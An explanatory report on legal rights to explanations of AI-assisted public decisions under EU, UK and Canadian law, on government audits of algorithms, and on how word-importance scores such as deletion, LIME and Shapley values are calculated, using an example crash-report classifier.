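An opaque classifier can meet all of these duties. The nearest thing to an objection to opacity is a recital in the AI Act, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own. Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement* quotes its warning that people may struggle to defend themselves when police systems are not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". The Act therefore classifies these systems as high-risk, but it does not ban opaque ones.

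### Article 86 and the "main elements of the decision"

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". Nearly every phrase of the official text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, limits this right.

The person must ask the deployer, so the driver of Unit 1 would write to the emergency service and would not need to contact the software vendor. The Act does not define "affected person". The term clearly includes an individual, but it is doubtful that a company could claim, since the right concerns effects on "health, safety or fundamental rights" and companies have only some fundamental rights.

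Article 86 applies when a deployer takes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision produces legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The emergency service could dispute that its choice of priority had such an effect. It would find it harder to dispute that the effect was adverse, because Article 86 refers to what the affected person "consider[s]" to be an adverse impact.

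Article 86 can apply to decisions made by a person as well as fully automated ones, although a recital narrows it somewhat by describing decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. An agency whose officials read the whole file and give the classifier little weight could therefore argue that it owes no explanation.

The Act does not define "main elements of the decision". Read narrowly, the phrase means the facts and grounds on which the deployer acted. The emergency service might write: "We gave the call second priority because the caller said the driver was breathing. Software suggested that priority and a dispatcher confirmed it." This explains the decision without explaining the model. The wording of Article 86 supports the narrow reading, since the only thing it requires the deployer to explain about the AI system is its "role".

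The narrow reading is hard to apply if the dispatcher accepted the rating without considering the call, because the decision then had no other grounds and any reasons attributed to the dispatcher would be invented. To state the main elements truthfully, the service would have to find out what in the call led the classifier to its rating. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The recital supports this by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights, and a person can't challenge a rating knowing only that a classifier produced it.

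Article 86's right to an explanation has three exceptions. It does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that reads incident reports and closes a motorway lane could therefore be high-risk without giving anyone a right to an explanation. EU or national law can also restrict the right, which matters most for police work. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values and algorithms, concludes that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it is limited and the GDPR overshadows it. That seems too pessimistic for decisions in which a person takes a real part, since the GDPR's right mainly covers decisions made without human involvement.

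### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Articles 6 to 27 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, as the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* states, because it is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. But the right covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

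Under the official text, Article 86 has no practical effect until 2 December 2027, although only the Court of Justice could settle the matter definitively. A claimant might argue that Article 86 can work without Article 6 because Annex III itself describes the systems it lists as high-risk. But under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system entered service before that date, the Act (apart from its list of prohibited practices) applies to the system's operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system now in use entered service before then.

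Public authorities have a further deadline. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads the dates the same way. For an emergency service, they work out as follows:

| Call classifier | When the service must comply |
|---|---|
| First in service before 2 December 2027, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |
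| First in service before 2 December 2027, with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| First in service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |

According to the EU regulation's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model entered the market. An emergency service could buy a classifier in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply if the vendor had sold the same design to someone else in 2027. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying language model could well count, though rewording one question in a prompt probably would not.

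### The GDPR and the logic of a decision

The GDPR applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable or list of uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A law, a contract or the person's explicit consent can permit such a decision, with safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

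The Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

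The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

The same gap can arise when a contractor classifies narratives and a regulator acts on the labels. If the regulator suspended almost every driver whom the contractor flagged, the flag could count as the decision under *SCHUFA*. If officials regularly read the narratives and rejected flags, it probably would not. Opening an investigation is a harder case, because it may not affect the driver significantly enough for the rule to apply.

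In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" must contain in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 gives a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

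A printout of RoBERTa's parameters would clearly fail this test, and so would a convincing account of how such classifiers generally work if this classifier had relied on something else. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that an explanation be faithful, so highlighting the phrase about the queue would not be enough if capital letters had produced the flag.

The Court also suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For a narrative, the agency would make a counterfactual edit, a small change to the text to see whether the category changes. It could delete "from an earlier crash" and tell the driver whether the flag disappeared. A credit applicant's income can be changed from €30,000 to €35,000, but a sentence has no such obvious scale, so the agency would have to choose which words to change.

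Trade secrets do not automatically defeat a request for an explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation, a procedure the Houston teachers did not have.

These rights have limits that matter for safety data. The GDPR protects individuals, so the haulage company has no claim of its own. Police who process data to investigate crime come under a separate directive, whose right of access does not mention the logic involved. National law can also restrict access to data that an agency processes for statistics. According to a recital, such processing assumes that nobody will use the data or the results to make decisions about particular people, so a statistics office that passed its labels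 to inspectors would undermine its case for the restriction.

### When opacity counted against a system

*SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concern what an organisation must disclose. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the Court went further and treated opacity as a reason not to use a type of system.

A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the booking details that airlines send to governments. Under an EU directive, officials automatically check these records against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court noted that human reviewers found at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches.

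The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Its second reason, which applies more widely, was that AI technology is opaque, so people might be unable to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. Officials could not then review the match properly, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

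An agency that uses a fine-tuned transformer could argue that the ruling does not apply to it, because the ruling interprets one directive and a stored copy of RoBERTa does not change its parameters while in use. A commercial model that the vendor updates without notice looks more like the systems the Court excluded, because the basis for flagging people can change without any official reviewing the change.

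The reasoning about remedies is harder to avoid by fixing a model's parameters, because the model is still just as opaque. How strongly that reasoning applies depends on what a reviewer can check. A passenger flag predicts something about a person that the booking does not state, so a reviewer who can't see the reasons has little to examine. But a reviewer can check the label "secondary crash" against the narrative. A label such as "likely to offend again" would have the same problem as the passenger flag, even if the classifier derived it from a police report.

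### The United Kingdom

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The requirement also covers many arm's-length bodies that provide public services. Each record begins with a short plain-language summary, followed by a detailed description of the tool's role in the decision, the human review, the model, the data and the risks.

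The standard is government policy and has no statutory basis. Departments can withhold some information, for example on national security grounds, and police forces and local councils can choose whether to take part. The driver of Unit 2 could learn from a record that a classifier exists and what it is for, but nothing about the driver's own crash.

Individual rights come from the UK's version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on any lawful basis except, in general, the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests". Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

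A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The safeguards would probably still apply if a dispatcher approved every rating in two seconds. Similar rules cover the police, but the police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Article 15 of the UK GDPR keeps the right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* do not bind British courts because they were decided after the UK left the EU's legal system, but judges may take them into account.

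### Canada's graded duty

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets management policy for the federal government, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions by federal departments. It does not cover classifiers that only code statistics, or the provincial and municipal police forces that write many of the country's crash reports.

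A department must first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, from level I (little or no impact, brief and reversible) to level IV (very high impact, irreversible). At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

The duty to explain is stricter at higher levels. At level I, a general explanation of common results is enough, for instance on a website. At level II, the department must explain a refusal or regulatory action if the person concerned asks. At levels III and IV, it must supply the explanation with the decision, so people receive it even if they don't know that software was involved.

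The directive is also more specific than Article 86 about what an explanation must contain. A meaningful explanation must cover the system's role, the data, the criteria the system applied and the output, and must justify the decision, including the principal factors that led to it. For a prompted language model, the department can state the criteria in the prompt, but that does not show how the model applied them. Like OMB's memorandum, the directive is an instruction to the government's own departments, although anyone can still ask a court to review an unreasonable federal decision.

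### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a regulator suspends the driver of Unit 2 after a classifier flags the narrative. The driver could ask for four things, and the laws differ in which they cover.

| What the driver wants to know | Main rules on it | What the regulator could provide |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role | Article 86; the notice duty in Article 26; the UK standard; Canada's directive | "A classifier flagged the crash, and an official then read the narrative and decided." |
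| The factors in this case | Article 86; GDPR Article 15; Canada's directive | "The officer wrote that you failed to slow for a queue from an earlier crash." |
| The logic in general | GDPR Article 15; the UK standard; Article 13, for the deployer only | A description of the data, the categories and the way the classifier assigns them |
| The records | Articles 12 and 26, without a right for the driver to see the logs; GDPR Article 15, for personal data | The stored narrative and label, with the model version and the official's action where the agency keeps them |

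An agency can still describe an opaque classifier's role and keep records. It can also describe the logic in general by explaining how it built and tested the classifier, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires more once the GDPR's right applies to a particular result.

Opacity matters most for explaining the factors in the case. An official who decided from the narrative can state them, but if the official only confirmed the label, the regulator has to establish what determined the classifier's output. Word-importance scores, which rate how much each word contributed to the output, could do this if they reflect the classifier's workings faithfully enough, but none of these laws sets a test for faithfulness.

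## What auditors ask for and what they have found

Unlike an explanation of one classification, an audit covers the whole system. The auditor checks whether the system does what the agency says it does, and tries to reconstruct past decisions from the agency's files. The error rate over thousands of crashes is one of the first things an auditor would check, though it is of little use to the driver of Unit 2.

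An auditor can check a classifier's precision and recall without knowing why it flagged any narrative. Suppose Kentucky published the precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.89 that RoBERTa achieved on 1,771 narratives. To check the precision, an auditor could read a random 100 of the 428 flagged narratives. If 91 describe secondary crashes, the true precision is probably between 0.86 and 0.96. Recall is harder to check because the 47 missed crashes are scattered among the 1,343 narratives that RoBERTa did not flag. A random 100 of those would contain three or four misses on average, but could easily contain two or six. The estimated recall would be 0.94 with two misses and 0.83 with six, so the auditor would have to read far more than 100.

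### The criteria

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices for agencies that use AI, with questions and procedures for auditors. For the several practices that concern traceability, auditors should collect the model, its code, its settings, and logs of changes and versions, and run test cases to see whether they can reproduce the results.

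GAO also expects agencies to decide in advance how much drift they will accept. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as officers writing longer narratives. Model drift is a change in how inputs relate to outputs, which could happen if officers began using "queue" mostly for roadworks.

GAO is less demanding about explanation. It says auditors should check whether the system gives its human supervisor "accurate and interpretable information", and whether outsiders can find out about its design, operation and limits. Neither practice requires a particular explanation method or a test of faithfulness. Experts at a GAO forum also wanted agencies to give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code, but an agency that rents a commercial model usually cannot do this.

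The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Agencies can choose whether to follow the framework, which a government notice, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), calls a "voluntary process". NIST separates transparency (what happened in the system) from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision, and what the output means to the user). An audit trail mainly supports transparency.

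NIST had already set out four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output. This is close to what researchers call faithfulness.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough. A crash classifier might return "cannot tell" for a four-word narrative.

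NIST's principles treat the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the decision, so a classifier can label a crash correctly even when the explanation for that label is inaccurate. The principles don't include a method auditors can use to measure how accurate an explanation is.

The national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint paper for public auditors, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. They warn that agencies often lack the skills to build machine learning systems and so rely on consultants or ready-made products they do not fully understand. The institutions want documentation that lets an auditor retrace how developers built and tested a model. GAO cites the paper when it suggests testing accuracy separately for each demographic group, since a good average can hide errors concentrated in one group.

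### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit had its own framework by January 2021, set out in *Understanding algorithms*. Its questions include whether an algorithm is explainable, whether the agency has weighed explainability against performance, and whether the agency keeps accessible logs. Without those logs, nobody can tell when someone changed the algorithm.

The court then applied the framework to nine systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the results don't represent Dutch government algorithms in general. The full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), describes how auditors read documents, interviewed staff and watched the systems at work. At least two people rated each safeguard as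 effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk. A system failed if the remaining risk was high on any key element.

Of the nine systems, three passed and six failed. All three that passed were technically simple: one matched traffic fines to addresses, one sent welfare fraud signals to municipalities, and one was a decision tree for medical fitness to drive. But four other simple systems failed. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. This was the most common fault, and it was unrelated to opacity.

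Four of the nine systems made some decisions automatically. In all four, applicants got some insight into the logic, for example through a letter, and could object. Three of those four failed the audit. The agencies had given people reasons but did not properly control who could alter the systems.

The police's Criminality Anticipation System, one of only two technically complex systems in the audit, forecast where and when crime was likely. It learned from past crime data, which may reflect where police had patrolled most heavily, and the police did not check its forecasts for bias. They also had not assessed its effects on privacy, and had collected data on nationality that the calculations did not use. The auditors could establish all this without explaining any individual forecast. The police did not fully accept the findings, and the auditors called their response worrying.

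NL Times (2023) reported that Dutch police had withdrawn another tool, which predicted whether people would become violent. They had planned to re-examine its validity but dropped the tool instead because they doubted it was useful. The police have since discontinued the Criminality Anticipation System as well.

The other complex system checked the quality of passport photographs. An outside supplier built and ran it under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The identity-data agency didn't know which features the software used and couldn't verify that it still did its job. The court said the algorithm had become a black box for the agency. In most cases, though, the auditors saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked. A better contract might have prevented the problem without making the software any simpler.

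### Audits since then

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's follow-up, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems across 70 organisations. The police had the most, with 23. Organisations had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk.

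In February 2026, Dutch inspectors reported on software that helps the probation service estimate the risk of reoffending in about 44,000 cases a year. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), they found the software was wrong 20% of the time. One of its algorithms, OxRec, had been applying the formula for suspects to people with convictions, and vice versa, since 2018. It also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, and in most cases it underestimated the risk. NL Times (2026) reported that the algorithm might also be discriminatory.

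The swapped formulas show that an audit can find errors that an explanation may not reveal. A perfectly faithful explanation of one suspect's score would have described how the formula weighed that person's history, but it would have given a judge no reason to suspect that the formula was meant for someone else.

American auditors have mostly examined how agencies govern AI. When GAO applied its framework to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), it looked at the two cybersecurity systems on the department's public list of AI systems. One was not AI, and DHS had not made sure that the data behind the other was reliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier AI contracts. None of these audits tested a language model that reads accident narratives.

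### The Homeland Security inventory

Outsiders need to know that a system exists before they can ask how well it works. OMB requires federal agencies to update their inventories of AI uses every year. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the early inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. The inventories still have gaps. According to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*, the FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory.

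DHS's January 2026 inventory has received the closest scrutiny. Nextgov reported in *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) that law enforcement was the most common use listed. GAO found in February that the inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public could not judge the risks of particular systems from the entries.

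These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because GAO did not examine whether the systems worked. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) gives the example of Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to identify people from faces and fingerprints. In response to the inventory's question about monitoring for harm, DHS said it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols". It published no results or error rate, both of which an auditor would ask to see.

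Some of the entries concern text. FedScoop reported in January that ICE uses commercial language models to review and categorise incoming tips, a task close to what a crash classifier does. Another ICE tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided it was not, reasoning that officers check each lead before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defence a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, but an auditor could test the claim by counting how often officers reject a lead. If they almost never do, either the tool is very accurate or the check is a formality, and checking a sample of the original documents would show which.

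DHS revised the inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. DHS had also downgraded a border identity system from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about that system's safeguards. An entry for AskTSA, which helped staff categorise questions from travellers, had disappeared without explanation. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses on an internal list that DHS had left out of the public one without formal justification.

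The criteria auditors apply can also change. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS's October 2026 policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. If the requirement for a safeguard has been waived, an auditor might find the safeguard missing and still have no breach to report.

### An audit trail for one crash

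An inventory entry describes a system, so reconstructing one decision takes a record of that decision. Suppose an agency runs an open language model on its own machines to find secondary crashes. Its trail for the example might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text as received | "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue from an earlier crash and struck Unit 1." Secondary-crash box empty. | Whether the label fits the narrative |
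| Model version | Stored copy 2, with its checksum (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) | Whether the agency used the model it had tested |
| Prompt version | Version 3, full wording | Which definition of a secondary crash applied |
| Settings | Random variation switched off | Whether a rerun ought to give the same answer |
| Output | YES, 4 May 2026 | Whether published totals match the stored labels |
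| Confidence | 0.92, written by the model | Whether about 92% of records with this score are correct |
| Explanation | "Unit 2 struck Unit 1 in a queue caused by a previous crash." | What the reviewer saw |
| Reviewer's action | Analyst read the narrative and changed the field to "yes" after 50 seconds | Whether a person made the decision, and how often people overrule the model |
| Later correction | 9 June: officer amended the narrative, since roadworks had caused the queue. Field changed to "no". | Where the mistake arose |

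The last row is useful only if the agency has kept the first. If the amended narrative had overwritten the original, the file would appear to show that the classifier had wrongly detected an earlier crash in a narrative about roadworks and that the analyst had agreed. With both versions on file, the auditor can see that the classifier's result and the analyst's review were correct for the original text, and that the officer had made the mistake.

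The same entries also let the agency and its auditors check many records at once, without an explanation method. If the agency finds a flaw in prompt version 3, it can list all the crashes that the prompt affected and reclassify them. If analysts accept 99% of labels after two seconds each, the auditor has reason to doubt that anyone is reading the narratives. The AI Act's logging duty does not expressly require most of these entries, so an agency would have to choose to keep them. It would also have to control who can edit them, which was the weak point in six of the nine Dutch cases.

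The trail does not show why the model answered YES. The stored explanation proves only what the analyst read on 4 May. When a supplier writes the explanations and keeps the model secret, there are also mathematical limits on what an outsider can verify.

### When the supplier changes the model

Reconstructing a decision means finding out from records what happened. Reproducing it means running the same text through the same model and getting the same label. An agency that rents a commercial model may be able to reconstruct a decision but not reproduce it.

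Suppose a supplier's model flags 428 of the Kentucky narratives in January. In June the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone and keeps the product name. In September an auditor reruns the narratives with the same prompt and settings and gets 431 flags. The totals are close, but the auditor compares individual records and finds that 20 of the January flags are gone and 23 new ones have appeared.

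The 43 differences have several possible causes. The supplier may have changed the model, or someone at the agency may have edited the January labels. Some labels may also vary from run to run, because hosted models can give different answers to the same text even with random variation switched off. Running the narratives several times in September would show how much today's model varies, but not how much the January model did, because that model no longer exists. The auditor can report that the result is not reproducible, but can't say which cause accounts for which record.

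Logging the model identifier with every call, as Rafe and Das did, helps only if the supplier changes the identifier when it changes the model. An agency can also keep a few hundred narratives with labels that people have checked, and run them through the model every week. A sudden shift in the answers would reveal a change within days, but would not restore access to the old model. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep a dated version available for as long as someone might challenge a decision. The surest protection is for the agency to hold its own copy of the model.

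If the agency no longer has the January model but kept the audit trail, people can still read the narratives and correct wrong labels, but they can no longer test the model that made the decisions. If the driver of Unit 2 asks in September whether the flag would have disappeared without the words "from an earlier crash", the agency can delete those words and run the text through the classifier again, but the answer will describe the new model.

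## How word-importance scores are calculated

Deleting "from an earlier crash" and running the classifier again on the narrative would show whether the flag on the driver of Unit 2 depended on those words. An analyst could calculate a simple set of word-importance scores by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the probability changed. Several other methods exist, and they can give different scores for the same narrative and classifier.

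Two phrases from the example are enough to show why. Call "the queue" Q and "an earlier crash" C. Suppose an analyst deletes one phrase, the other or both, and an invented classifier returns these probabilities of a secondary crash:

| Phrases present | Text the classifier receives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Unit 2 failed to slow for from and struck Unit 1." | 0.10 |
| Q only | "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue from and struck Unit 1." | 0.20 |
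| C only | "Unit 2 failed to slow for from an earlier crash and struck Unit 1." | 0.40 |
| Both | "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue from an earlier crash and struck Unit 1." | 0.90 |

Together the phrases raise the probability by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. Q alone adds 0.10 and C alone adds 0.30. The other 0.40 appears only when both are present, which makes sense because neither a queue nor an earlier crash alone makes this a secondary crash. Much of the difference between methods is in how they assign that 0.40 to the two phrases.

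### Deleting a word

The deletion score of a word is the probability of the chosen category for the full text, minus the probability for the text without that word:

score of word j = p(full text) − p(text without word j)

*AISA* (2026) applies this formula to a classifier that assigns injury codes to accounts of highway construction accidents. A large positive score means the word supported the code, a negative score means it counted against the code, and a score near zero means the result did not depend on the word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) had already used this idea, deleting words, phrases and even single numbers inside the network. A deletion that improved the result pointed to something the model was wrongly relying on.

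In the example, Q scores 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and C scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The scores add up to 1.20, although the phrases raised the probability by only 0.80, because both scores include the 0.40 that the phrases add only in combination. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that deletion scores need not add up to the total change in output. In its more extreme case, two inputs that do nothing alone but together raise the output from 0 to 1 each score 1.

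Deletion can also understate the importance of phrases that repeat the same information. If the officer had written both "secondary crash" and "caused by an earlier crash", removing only one of them might leave the probability at 0.90. Both would then score zero, and a reader might conclude that neither mattered.

The method requires no access to the model's parameters, only one run per word plus one for the original, or 17 runs for the 16-word example and about 65 for a Texas narrative of median length. It also directly shows what the driver wants to know, which is what would happen without one phrase. The scores are misleading if read as shares of the result.

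### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing many combinations of words and summarising the results with a simple formula. They called the method LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a narrative, it works like this:

1. Make many variants of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run every variant through the classifier and record the probability.
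3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the analyst sets.
4. Choose a small number of words, perhaps ten, and find the numbers w that make the following sum as small as possible:

sum over all variants of weight × [classifier's probability − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)]²

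Here z₁ is 1 if word 1 is present in the variant and 0 if not, and w₁ is that word's score. The resulting model resembles the readable classifier based on weighted word counts, but it approximates the opaque classifier only for text close to one narrative.

Suppose the original text has a weight of 1, each variant with one phrase missing has 0.5, and the variant with neither has 0.2. The best-fitting formula then gives Q a score of 0.38 and C a score of 0.58. It predicts 0.86 for the full narrative, for which the classifier returned 0.90, and −0.10 for the variant with neither phrase, which is impossible for a probability. A formula that only adds scores can't reproduce an effect that needs both phrases. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no faithful explanation of this form may exist when a classifier is very non-linear even close to the original text, and they suggest reporting how well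 the formula fits.

The scores also depend on how the variants are weighted. If all four variants count equally, the scores are 0.30 and 0.50. If σ is so small that variants further from the original barely count, the scores approach the deletion scores of 0.50 and 0.70. A reviewer looking at highlighted words would probably not know about σ.

LIME also draws its variants at random, so a second run can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty. In its standard form for text, LIME removes every copy of a word at once, so removing "Unit" in the example would strip the label from both vehicles.

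Like deletion, LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but it must run the classifier far more times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Each explanation for an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed in different combinations. Applied to a classifier, his method treats the two phrases as players and the probability as their winnings. The analyst removes both phrases, then puts them back one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the probability rises at each step.

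If Q goes in first, it adds 0.10, and C then adds 0.70. If C goes in first, it adds 0.30, and Q then adds 0.50. Q's Shapley value is the average of 0.10 and 0.50, which is 0.30. C's is the average of 0.70 and 0.30, which is 0.50. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.80 because each includes half of the shared 0.40.

For n phrases, the value of phrase i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

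S is any set of phrases other than i, |S| is the number of phrases in it, and v(S) is the probability when only those phrases are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before i. With two phrases in total, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version for machine learning, called SHAP. They showed that LIME and several other methods all describe a prediction as a starting value plus one score per input. Within that group, they proved, only Shapley values have three properties:

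- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the original scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The LIME scores in the example do not satisfy local accuracy, because they and the starting value of −0.10 add up to 0.86 instead of 0.90. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's calculation produce Shapley values. A variant with k of the n phrases present gets a weight of (n − 1) / [Nₖ × k × (n − k)], where Nₖ is the number of possible variants with k phrases. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the formula to match the classifier's scores for both exactly. In the example, the formula must start at 0.10 and end at 0.90, and the best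 fit to the two variants in between again gives 0.30 for Q and 0.50 for C. Software packages call this calculation Kernel SHAP.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. An exact calculation needs one for every combination of words, or 2ⁿ runs for n words. Scoring each of the 16 words in the example separately would take 65,536 runs, and a 65-word narrative would take more than 10¹⁹. Analysts therefore run only a sample of the combinations, so the scores they report for longer narratives are usually estimates.

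### What fills the gap

Shapley's formula does not define what it means for a phrase to be absent. Deleting "the queue" leaves "failed to slow for from an earlier crash", which no officer would write. The classifier's output of 0.40 for that text may reflect the missing queue or the broken English. To avoid this, an analyst can fill the gap with a marker for a hidden word, words from other narratives, or words a language model predicts for that position.

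Suppose the analyst replaces "the queue" with "traffic" but still deletes C. The text that keeps only C now reads "Unit 2 failed to slow for traffic from an earlier crash and struck Unit 1." That still describes something close to a queue, and the classifier returns 0.70. The other three probabilities stay the same.

| Method | "The queue" deleted | "The queue" replaced with "traffic" |
|---|---|---|
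| Shapley values | Q 0.30, C 0.50 | Q 0.15, C 0.65 |
| Effect of removing one phrase | Q 0.50, C 0.70 | Q 0.20, C 0.70 |

Q's Shapley value has halved, and C now looks more than four times as important as Q. Neither the classifier nor the narrative has changed. Both pairs of Shapley values are correct, and both add up to 0.80. The value of 0.30 comes from comparing "the queue" with leaving those words out, and 0.15 comes from comparing it with "traffic". If the dispute is about whether vehicles were queuing or merely moving slowly, the comparison with "traffic" is more useful.

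Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that because of this freedom, the uniqueness proof gives no reason to trust a particular set of scores. One popular approach averages the model's output over past records that share the values still present. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a model that forecast the progress of diabetes from ten measurements but ignored seven of them. All seven received nonzero scores because they were correlated with the measurements the model used. An agency that ran the same check to see whether a classifier used a driver's sex could wrongly conclude that it did.

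They prefer to replace each absent input with a fixed reference value, which guarantees a score of zero for any input the model ignores. But according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the scores are highly sensitive to the choice of reference value, and a neutral one rarely exists for tabular data. The criteria for choosing one can also be unclear, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

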